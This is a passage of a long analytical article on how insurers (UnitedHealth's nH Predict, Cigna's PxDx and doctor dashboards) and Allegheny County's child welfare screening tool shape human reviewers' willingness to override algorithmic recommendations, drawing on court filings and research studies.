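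In an *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota largely accepted the plaintiffs' argument about coordinators. She called documents about them "directly relevant" and ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on evaluation, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The order covers coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. She refused to make UnitedHealth produce the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee.

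Elkins also ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not its source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs will learn more about how the company used the software than about how it makes its calculations. The records start before July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare how naviHealth rewarded and disciplined staff before and after it began working for UnitedHealth. Elkins found only that the records are relevant and did not decide whether the allegations are true.

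Personnel files may not settle the matter either. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth, says under oath that the files generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands, and that they record dismissals with standard codes such as "voluntary" or "involuntary". A file could show that a coordinator was dismissed but not that she had missed a length-of-stay target. Scorecards, bonus rules and managers' emails would be better evidence.

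Comparing the dates when coverage ended with the dates nH Predict had estimated would be better still. The two would likely cluster somewhat even without a target, because coordinators use the estimates to schedule reviews. But scheduling would not easily explain much tighter clustering when the margin went from 3% to 1%.

The plaintiffs describe their experiences as remarkably similar. Coverage ended after about 8 days for one patient, 14 for another and 19 for Lokken, and one patient was refused any nursing home or similar care. Without nH Predict's estimate for each patient, these numbers do not show that the company followed the algorithm. Patients in a lawsuit are also not a random sample.

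### The timetable and the Humana case

UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to produce the records. Elkins extended the deadline to 29 April (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The company then asked for another short extension, which she granted (*Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

The next big decision is class certification, which will determine whether the named plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' motion, 4 March 2027 for UnitedHealth's opposition and 5 April 2027 for the plaintiffs' reply. The case is to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

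Those dates may have changed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records a hearing on 1 September 2026 at which Elkins gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. She also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because one of the plaintiffs' claims is that members overpaid for their insurance. The plaintiffs had opposed adding it, arguing in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had known about this claim for years.

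naviHealth also works for other insurers, and Humana faces a parallel lawsuit in Kentucky, *Barrows v. Humana*. The *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) in that case accuses Humana of using nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The two companies could have used the same software differently, so evidence about UnitedHealth's targets would not show that Humana had any.

### What the 90% figure measures

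In September 2026, social media posts claimed, as breaking news, that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90% error rate. The story was nearly three years old, as Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The 90% figure comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*).

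Suppose there were 10,000 denials. If patients appealed 0.2% of them and won 90% of those appeals, 18 of the 20 appealed denials would be reversed, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. The error rate would be 0.18% if all the unreviewed denials were correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong. The appeals alone don't show where in that range the true rate falls.

Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. If 20% of the 10,000 denials were wrong, 2,000 patients would have been wrongly denied and 8,000 rightly denied. Eighteen appeals from the first group and two from the second would produce the 90% reversal rate, assuming appeals always reach the right answer. Wrongly denied patients would then be 36 times as likely to appeal as the others. With an error rate of 50%, they would have to be only nine times as likely. Illness could also keep many wrongly denied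 patients from appealing, so a low appeal rate does not show that most patients accept their denials as fair.

A reversed denial also doesn't necessarily mean that nH Predict made a mistake. The software's estimate of how long a stay will last can be close to the average for similar patients even when ending one patient's coverage on that date is wrong. An appeal may also depend on records that the first reviewer never saw.

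The plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 80% of appeals against denials of prior authorization (approval before care begins). UnitedHealth Group denies that this is true of its own denials. Any such rate has the same weakness as the 90% figure, because it covers only people who appealed.

Independent doctors could estimate the real error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points. The March order also involves 300 members, but it requires UnitedHealth to supply only the names and contact details of the staff involved in ending their coverage. A review of denials would miss any patients whom coordinators had persuaded to leave early without a formal denial.

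### The Senate's denial rates

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures that do not depend on appeals. Its majority staff reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, rose from 8.7% of requests in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

The plaintiffs link this rise to nH Predict, and the March order notes that the rise came after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and the software. The timing makes the link worth investigating, but the figures are a poor test of the length-of-stay target. They count requests for prior authorization, so a stay that naviHealth approved and then cut short on the seventeenth day would not count as a denial. They also include rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict, according to Druga. UnitedHealth Group adds that the subcommittee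 also examined other tools, including one that automated some authorizations. The figures end in 2022, before the 1% target took effect.

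## Cigna: minutes allowed per case

An employer can discourage disagreement with a time quota as well as with an adherence target like the one STAT described at naviHealth. Former doctors at the health insurer Cigna say it set such a quota. The dispute covers two processes. In PxDx, software picks out claims to deny, and doctors sign the denials in batches. In ordinary review, a nurse recommends a denial and a doctor makes the decision, while a monthly spreadsheet tracks how many cases each doctor clears. Because a nurse makes the recommendation, ordinary review is not an algorithm case, but it shows how a time quota affects a reviewer.

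### PxDx: denials signed in batches

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a doctor bills for something on the list, software compares the codes on the bill with the approved diagnoses. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a Cigna medical director, who can deny it as not medically necessary.

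In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims without reading them in two months of 2022. According to internal records, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the denials. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

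At four minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 20,000 hours, or more than 60 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing a small claim could cost more than paying it. Cigna had therefore been paying many such claims without looking at them. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If doctors had not been able to sign denials quickly, Cigna might have paid such small claims automatically rather than reviewing them carefully.

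Overriding a denial is much slower than signing denials in batches. In the four minutes it might take to read one patient's file, a doctor could sign 24 batches of fifty, or 1,200 denials. The file may contain a good reason to pay. Nick van Terheyden, a patient with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim through PxDx and denied it again on appeal, because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

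Cigna says the reporting misrepresents PxDx. According to its web page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx speeds up payment, covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna says PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also says the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and patients who used an in-network doctor should not receive a bill. Doctors can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna adds that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that any savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans. It compares PxDx to Medicare's code checks, but ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds.

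The 94% figure is compatible with the reporters' numbers. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx would have checked about 5 million claims in those two months. But the figure measures how often the codes matched, not how carefully doctors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. The number of those claims that doctors decided to pay would be a better measure of their review.

Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing with a statement from each side. It states there that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial, but it does not give its own figure.

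In its answer to a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) admits using the process to determine medical necessity but denies that it is an "algorithm". PxDx matches codes and, according to the company, involves no machine learning. But a program that applies fixed rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, and a doctor who paid a claim PxDx had flagged for denial would be overriding it.

### Ordinary review and the productivity dashboard

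Cigna requires prior authorization for many expensive treatments. Its nurses can approve a request themselves, but they pass it to a medical director if they think Cigna should deny it or are unsure. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022, said her managers cared more about speed than about getting decisions right (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases...*).

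Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 medical directors a spreadsheet, called a dashboard, that let them compare their output with their colleagues'. It gave a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna says these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as the most time they should spend.

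The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula from the dashboards for January and February 2022:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

For a doctor with several types of case, the formula adds up the allotted minutes for all of them. It matched the scores of 87% of the doctors listed and came within 1 or 2 percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and the formula might be too, but did not say what was wrong. Serious errors in the copy would probably have prevented such a close fit.

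Suppose a doctor works 160 hours in a month, or 9,600 minutes, and handles only prior authorizations. If she spends eight minutes on each, she completes 1,200 cases and scores 1,200 × 4 / 9,600, or 50%. To score 70%, she has to complete 1,680 cases, in an average of about 5.7 minutes each. If she also spends an hour of every eight-hour day in meetings, she has only five minutes per case.

Cigna told the reporters that the metric compared the time doctors spent on medical judgment with the time they spent on other work, such as meetings and training. The formula would make that comparison if every doctor took exactly the allotted time. But the doctor in the example who scores 50% spends all her hours on cases, and her score is low only because she takes longer than the allotted time. Some of Cigna's doctors scored above 100%, which would be impossible if the score were a share of their working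 time.

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required her to reach at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. If the formula and the four-minute allotment were the same then as in 2022, she could average no more than about 5.7 minutes per prior authorization.

Day refused to change how she worked. She appealed to human resources, which replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to". Cigna did not fire her, and she retired in late spring 2022.

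### Why the quota favours agreement

Disagreeing with a nurse took Day much longer than agreeing. According to Day, a doctor who accepted a nurse's recommendation to deny could paste in the denial text the nurse had prepared. She and another former medical director said that people at Cigna called this "click and close". Before Day reversed a recommendation, she might read the patient's records, the guidelines and medical studies. She does not say that anyone forbade her to disagree, and on a call she recorded, her supervisor told her that nobody was asking her not to do quality work.

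Suppose a doctor takes three minutes to agree with a recommendation and twenty to reverse one. If she has to average 5.7 minutes per case, she can reverse about 16 recommendations in 100, so the required score of 70% has much the same effect as an adherence target of 84%. To score 100%, she could reverse only about 6 in 100.

This calculation assumes that Day already knows which recommendations are wrong, but she often had to read the file to find out. In one case, a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient's injury was to the hip and the scan was necessary. In another, the nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, which Day said would almost certainly have led to a denial.

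If a proper check takes ten minutes and a quick agreement takes three, a doctor who averages 5.7 minutes per file can properly check only about 39 files in 100. If she picks those files at random, about 61% of the nurses' mistakes will be in the others.

Her score also gave her no credit for the mistakes she caught. The reporters' formula counts a wrong decision as much as a right one. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but that nobody would tell them.

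Cigna argues that a doctor in a hurry would approve requests, because denials take longer. They need a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and possibly a second review or a call to the patient's doctor, the company says. But another former medical director told the reporters that denying was far quicker because the nurse supplied the wording.

Both could be right about different cases. Approving a new request may well be faster than denying it, but nurses had already done some of the work of denying many of the requests that reached Day. If Cigna is right that approving was faster even for these requests, the quota encouraged doctors to override the nurses and approve treatment they might have refused after a closer look. Cigna could test this by comparing how long its doctors took to approve and to deny requests that nurses had recommended denying.

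### Cigna's reply on pay and discipline

Cigna said it does not allow medical directors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and that it expects thorough, independent reviews. It said it had never heard of "click and close" and would not tolerate the practice. The company called Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose views did not accurately represent its medical directors' work. It said the improvement plan was meant to help her meet "the most basic standards to support patient care", and that it had found no wrongdoing when she complained.

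Cigna first said that it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough doctors, not to evaluate them. It later said that managers might use the metric as "one data point" when a doctor was a significant outlier. Day's improvement plan seems inconsistent with the first statement. She was not much of an outlier in January 2022, when a third of her colleagues scored lower, though she may have ranked lower in 2020.

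Cigna says medical directors' pay did not depend on denials or on their handle time for cases. But in a 2019 email, Day's boss told her that transaction volume was one of the factors in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Both statements could be true, since a bonus can depend on how many cases a doctor clears without depending on what she decides or how long any one case takes. But to clear more cases in the same hours, a doctor has to spend less time on each.

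The emails and the improvement plan are good evidence that Cigna pressured one doctor to work faster. The dashboards do not show whether faster doctors made more mistakes, or how many patients wrongly lost coverage. Cigna could find out by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of decisions by fast and slow medical directors.

Cigna told the reporters that it was reassessing its use of the dashboard because the dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion". Cigna (2026) later said it had dropped prior authorization for 345 tests, procedures and services, which cut the number of medical requests by about 15%. With the same number of doctors, that would leave about 18% more time for each remaining request, if Cigna let the doctors use it.

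### Lawsuits over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a California federal court in July 2023. Their plan documents stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm make the decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had only pushed the button. But if the patients prove their account, the doctors' signatures alone will not satisfy the plan.

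Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx to review the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. The remaining legal claims are that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Of the two who remain, only one can still bring the California claim.

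Another proposed class action in Connecticut, listed in Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), makes similar allegations. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" news article. Lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class certification and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

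### Official inquiries

At least one regulator had come across PxDx before the news reports. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Stipulation and Consent Order* (2022) recommends that Cigna move a paragraph in its PxDx denial letters to avoid confusion.

After the reports, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna how many PxDx claims each doctor had denied and how often patients had appealed and won. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that state regulators and the Department of Labor had also expressed concern, and that two organizations that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. In April 2024, Rucker and Armstrong reported that the Labor Department was still examining such practices. The committee's chair was still monitoring the matter after Cigna had shared some details.

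Maine's insurance regulator has since examined whether Cigna's prior authorization decisions met legal requirements such as deadlines. It did not test how many minutes doctors spent on them. Maine law gives insurers no more than 72 hours to answer a non-urgent request and treats the request as approved if they miss that deadline. Mayette, Rampulla and Whalen (2026), in *Examination Report of Cigna Health & Life Insurance Company*, found that Cigna was late on 61 of 299 such requests from 2023 and had wrongly denied 34 of those. Cigna accepted nearly all of these findings and said it had been short of staff.

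Deadlines like these give an insurer a good reason to track its doctors' output. But they limit only how long a patient waits for an answer, and an insurer can also meet them by hiring more doctors instead of limiting the time each doctor spends on a file.

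## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: overrides that are counted and explained

Former Cigna doctors say they did not have time to disagree with the algorithm. At the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, supervisors fill out a form when they override the algorithm, and an analytics team counts the overrides. The county has also let researchers analyse its decision records and watch its staff at work. Their studies give some idea of whether the overrides were good decisions. Nobody outside naviHealth and Cigna can yet judge this for overrides at those companies.

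### How a score becomes a default

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool turns records about the people named in a report, such as earlier child welfare cases and criminal history, into a score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years because of safety problems. The first version, which ran until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again and showed staff the higher of the two scores.

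State law requires the county to investigate some reports, including those of sexual abuse or bodily injury. The county has more discretion over reports of problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

A call screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). A supervisor reads the recommendation and the score, then decides. For most reports, she can depart from the score without filling in an override form.

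A removal score of 18 or more triggers the high-risk protocol, and the screen shows a message that the report is a mandatory screen-in. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that, despite the word "mandatory", a supervisor can still screen the report out if she records her reasons so they can be reviewed. Investigation is therefore the default, and only a supervisor who rejects it has to explain her decision. The tool can also show a mandatory screen-out message, which makes screening out the default for low-risk reports. The pressure workers described came mainly from the high-risk protocol.

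Between August 2016 and May 2018, that protocol applied to 26% of the children in reports that the county could choose whether to investigate, according to Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

Staff often overrode the tool's high-risk default. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screened in 66% of the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory screen-in between August 2016 and December 2017. Cheng and colleagues reported 79% for a period ending in May 2018, but they counted children rather than reports and used data that the county later told them to replace. In the replacement data, the overall share of children investigated was about ten percentage points lower, so the 79% is probably too high.

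At 79% adherence, these supervisors still overrode about one in five flags, so they were willing to disagree with the algorithm. The figures do not show how many more flags they would have overridden without having to explain themselves.

### What the workers described

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline in July 2021 and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and they watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. Their evidence about pressure therefore comes more from what staff told them than from decisions they saw.

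Some workers had attended the analytics team's monthly meetings, and others had only heard of them. Nobody had told the workers of a limit on overrides, but one supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk reports went to investigation.

The tool's designers required a written explanation because they wanted supervisors to slow down and think, and because they wanted to hear about scores that might be wrong. Supervisors found the form tedious, and one said that nobody usually acknowledged what they wrote. Other workers received replies that they considered dismissive or even hostile. "We are told why we're wrong," one of them said. Supervisors might have thought the form worth their time if their comments had led to better scores, but when the only reply is a defence of the tool, they have done extra work only to be corrected.

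One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. Then, while a researcher watched, the screener saw a high score and switched a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the high-risk protocol, so the screener could have screened the report out without an override form. The screener felt obliged to do more than the county's written rule required. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and the high score may also have given the screener a real reason to worry.

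Supervisors who followed a flag against their own judgment also heard complaints from the caseworkers who had to visit the family. Caseworkers do not see the score, so a supervisor could not easily explain why she had sent them. During the researchers' visit, one supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13, partly to avoid adding to the caseworkers' workload. A screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool.

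Staff may also be able to avoid an override by changing what they enter. Workers sometimes ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how the score changed. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when choosing allegation types, because a long list might raise the score unfairly. If entering less keeps a score at 17 instead of 18, the supervisor can screen the report out without a form, and the analytics team has no override to count. To prevent such gaming, the county had told staff little about how the model worked. Many staff distrusted the tool as a result, and they experimented with it anyway.

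Kawakami and colleagues describe the pressure as workers perceived it. They do not report that the county disciplined anyone for overriding the tool, denied anyone a raise or capped the number of overrides. The analytics team may have tracked overrides only to learn where the model was failing. In the naviHealth case, by contrast, former employees told STAT that they could lose their jobs for missing a target.

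Some staff resented the score, but all four supervisors and several screeners used it when they were unsure, and one screener thought it had made decisions more consistent.

### When the tool showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so the tool calculated risk from incomplete information. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The fault had created a test similar to an experiment in which staff are deliberately shown wrong scores, which would have been unethical to run.

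Staff were less likely to follow a flag when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged wrongly. The 66% includes the wrongly flagged reports, so the rate for correctly flagged ones must have been higher. If 200 of every 1,000 flags were wrong, for example, staff would have screened in 114 of those 200 reports and 546 (68%) of the other 800.

Staff also noticed when a score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county opened a case for services in more than half of the first group and in 15% of the second. This suggests that staff recognized families who needed help rather than ignoring the tool at random.

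The staff could do this because they still had the call and the original records. Many had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might not do as well. By the 2021 interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

The result is less certain for two reasons. First, a recalculated score can differ from the original because someone's role in the case changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged abuser. If investigations uncovered such changes, the reports that staff chose to investigate would be more likely to look as if they had originally been scored too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had much less effect than the database fault. Second, a wrongly flagged report may still have needed investigation, since a report with a true score of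 17 may describe a child in danger.

### What overrides did to racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues compared the hotline workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every report with a score of 15 or more and no others. In their original paper, this rule would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when workers made the decisions.

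The county then sent the researchers better data, which changed the numbers but not the main finding. The table shows the corrected figures. The last row adds a stricter rule and comes from the shares of children the tool flagged as mandatory.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
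| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The first rule would investigate about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for the workers. The stricter rule, which uses the mandatory flags alone, would investigate 27%. Both rules produce a wider gap than the workers did, so this does not depend on automation leading to more investigations.

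Workers overrode the rule in both directions for children of both races, including by screening in some Black children whom the rule would have left out. They considered what the caller had alleged and facts the tool could not use. Although they did not set out to close the racial gap in every case, their decisions together narrowed it. A gap does not prove unfair treatment, because one group of children may need help more often than another. But following the score without exception would have widened the county's existing gap considerably.

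Stapleton and colleagues concluded that comparing the workers' decisions with the tool's cannot show which were more accurate. In the original analysis, 51.0% of the tool's decisions were correct, compared with 46.5% of the workers'. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers.

The measure is also doubtful. It counts an investigation as correct if the county later removed the child from home or someone soon reported the child again. But an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and workers said they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now, not what might happen over two years.

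### The case for following the score

The county had good reasons to want staff to take high scores seriously. Before the tool arrived, staff screened in only 58% of the reports that the tool would have given a mandatory flag. Afterwards, they screened in 71%. The total share of reports they investigated stayed near 45%, probably because the county could not afford more, so families with lower scores received fewer visits. The investigations also seemed better targeted, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found that 21% of investigated reports led to a new case for services, up from 18%.

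If the number of investigations is fixed, a supervisor who accepts a flag on a family they think is safe takes a caseworker away from another family. But a mistaken override can leave a child in danger.

The county commissioned the 2019 evaluation from Stanford researchers. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the findings, decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less so. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened.

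Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) examined a later version of the tool. Children under the high-risk protocol became substantially more likely to face an investigation, but the chance that an investigated child's family would then be accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. This drop would be expected if supervisors were sending caseworkers to families who did not need them. It could also reflect other changes in the county's practice, because the acceptance rate also fell among abuse reports that the county must investigate.

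*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, in a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, found that introducing the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals from home. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes for a group affected by a policy with the change for an unaffected group. The draft discloses that two of its authors had worked under contract to the county, and Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to develop the tool. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* has since published the study (Rittenhouse et al., 2026).

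Rittenhouse and colleagues' result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the tool alone would have widened the gap. Both studies examine workers who have the tool, but Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with workers who do not, while Cheng and colleagues compare them with the tool by itself. A score can make human decisions more even-handed and still produce a wider gap if workers cannot override it.

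Some of the best evidence for investigating high-risk cases by default comes from *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, which compares children just above the threshold for that default with children just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical in other respects. Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries in the next two months and received more preventive care.

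This suggests that children can benefit when staff accept such a default, even if some do so reluctantly. But the finding provides little evidence about overrides. The default can only help children whom staff investigated because of it. If a supervisor would have screened a child out on either side of the line, the default made no difference to that child, and the study cannot show whether the supervisor was right.

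### A Colorado trial without a penalty

Staff can also benefit from a score without any pressure to follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20, like the one in Allegheny County, for about half of the families, chosen at random.

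Managers encouraged the teams to use the score, but the teams faced no professional repercussions for ignoring it and didn't have to justify disagreeing with it. No score made investigation the default. The teams still wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. The estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large a little less than 5% of the time.

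The teams achieved this without following the score more closely. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from those children, but Grimon and Mills traced it to 544 children in overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and removed them from the sample.

With the score in front of them, the teams chose different children at each level of risk. They also talked more about custody, the other children in the family, and what was new in the latest report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation. A manager who judged the tool by how often the teams followed it would have concluded that it had no effect.

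Grimon and Mills also estimated what a mandatory threshold would have added. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams did not have the score, but only 0.1 above when they could see it. A mandate would therefore have caught many children missed by teams without the score, but few additional children once teams could see it. This is only an estimate, because the county never tried a mandate, and the difference between the two figures is imprecise.

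The trial does not show that Allegheny County's staff would do better without their override form. The Colorado teams decided by consensus, which may have protected them from mistakes that a single supervisor would make. Neither group in the trial faced any penalty, so the results cannot show how a penalty would have affected them.

### What teams say when they disagree with a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports soon after the county introduced a similar tool. A random subset of the teams could see the risk score, and they looked at it only after their first discussion.

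When the score matched what the teams already thought, they accepted it without question. When it did not, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong, such as too much weight on old cases or missing information about a recent divorce. They mostly ignored scores in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 made them take the missing information more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing the family. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

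These teams may have been too quick to dismiss the tool. People who look for flaws only in the scores they dislike will miss some good advice, and a rule that makes staff explain their disagreement could help. But the Colorado trial found benefits even though teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, so a weak link between scores and decisions does not prove that the staff wasted the information.

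One team in Douglas County also voiced the worry that Allegheny's workers described, fearing that a supervisor would reverse their decision to screen out a report "because of the score". It was an isolated remark, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more or less frank. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff might have deferred to the tool more if they had expected supervisors to challenge them routinely.

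### Why the findings fit together, and how to measure the pressure

Allegheny's staff could override many bad scores and still let others stand because of pressure. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty first deters the overrides a reviewer is least sure of. A supervisor who sees that a flag rests on a mistake will probably fill in the form. If the allegation is mild and she only suspects the score is too high, she may let the investigation go ahead. Researchers would then find, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, that staff override wrong flags more often than right ones, even if the form had discouraged some correct overrides.

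The studies also cover different years. The wrong scores date from 2016 and 2017, while the interviews took place in 2021. Workers believed by then that they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They may have been right, but the published override rates end in 2018, too early to confirm it.

None of these studies measures the pressure itself. That would require making disagreement harder or easier without changing the score. The county's records allow a partial test, because the mandatory message and the written explanation both begin at a removal score of 18. A sudden jump in investigations between 17 and 18 would show the combined effect of the message, the written explanation and the knowledge that overrides are counted, but not how much each contributed.

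The county could separate them with a small experiment. For a random half of the reports with mandatory flags, supervisors would write a short explanation whether they investigated or not. For the other half, they would explain only their overrides, as they do now. If supervisors overrode more often when they had to explain either choice, the current requirement must have been discouraging overrides. Following up on the children in both groups would show whether the extra overrides had spared families needless investigations or left children at risk.

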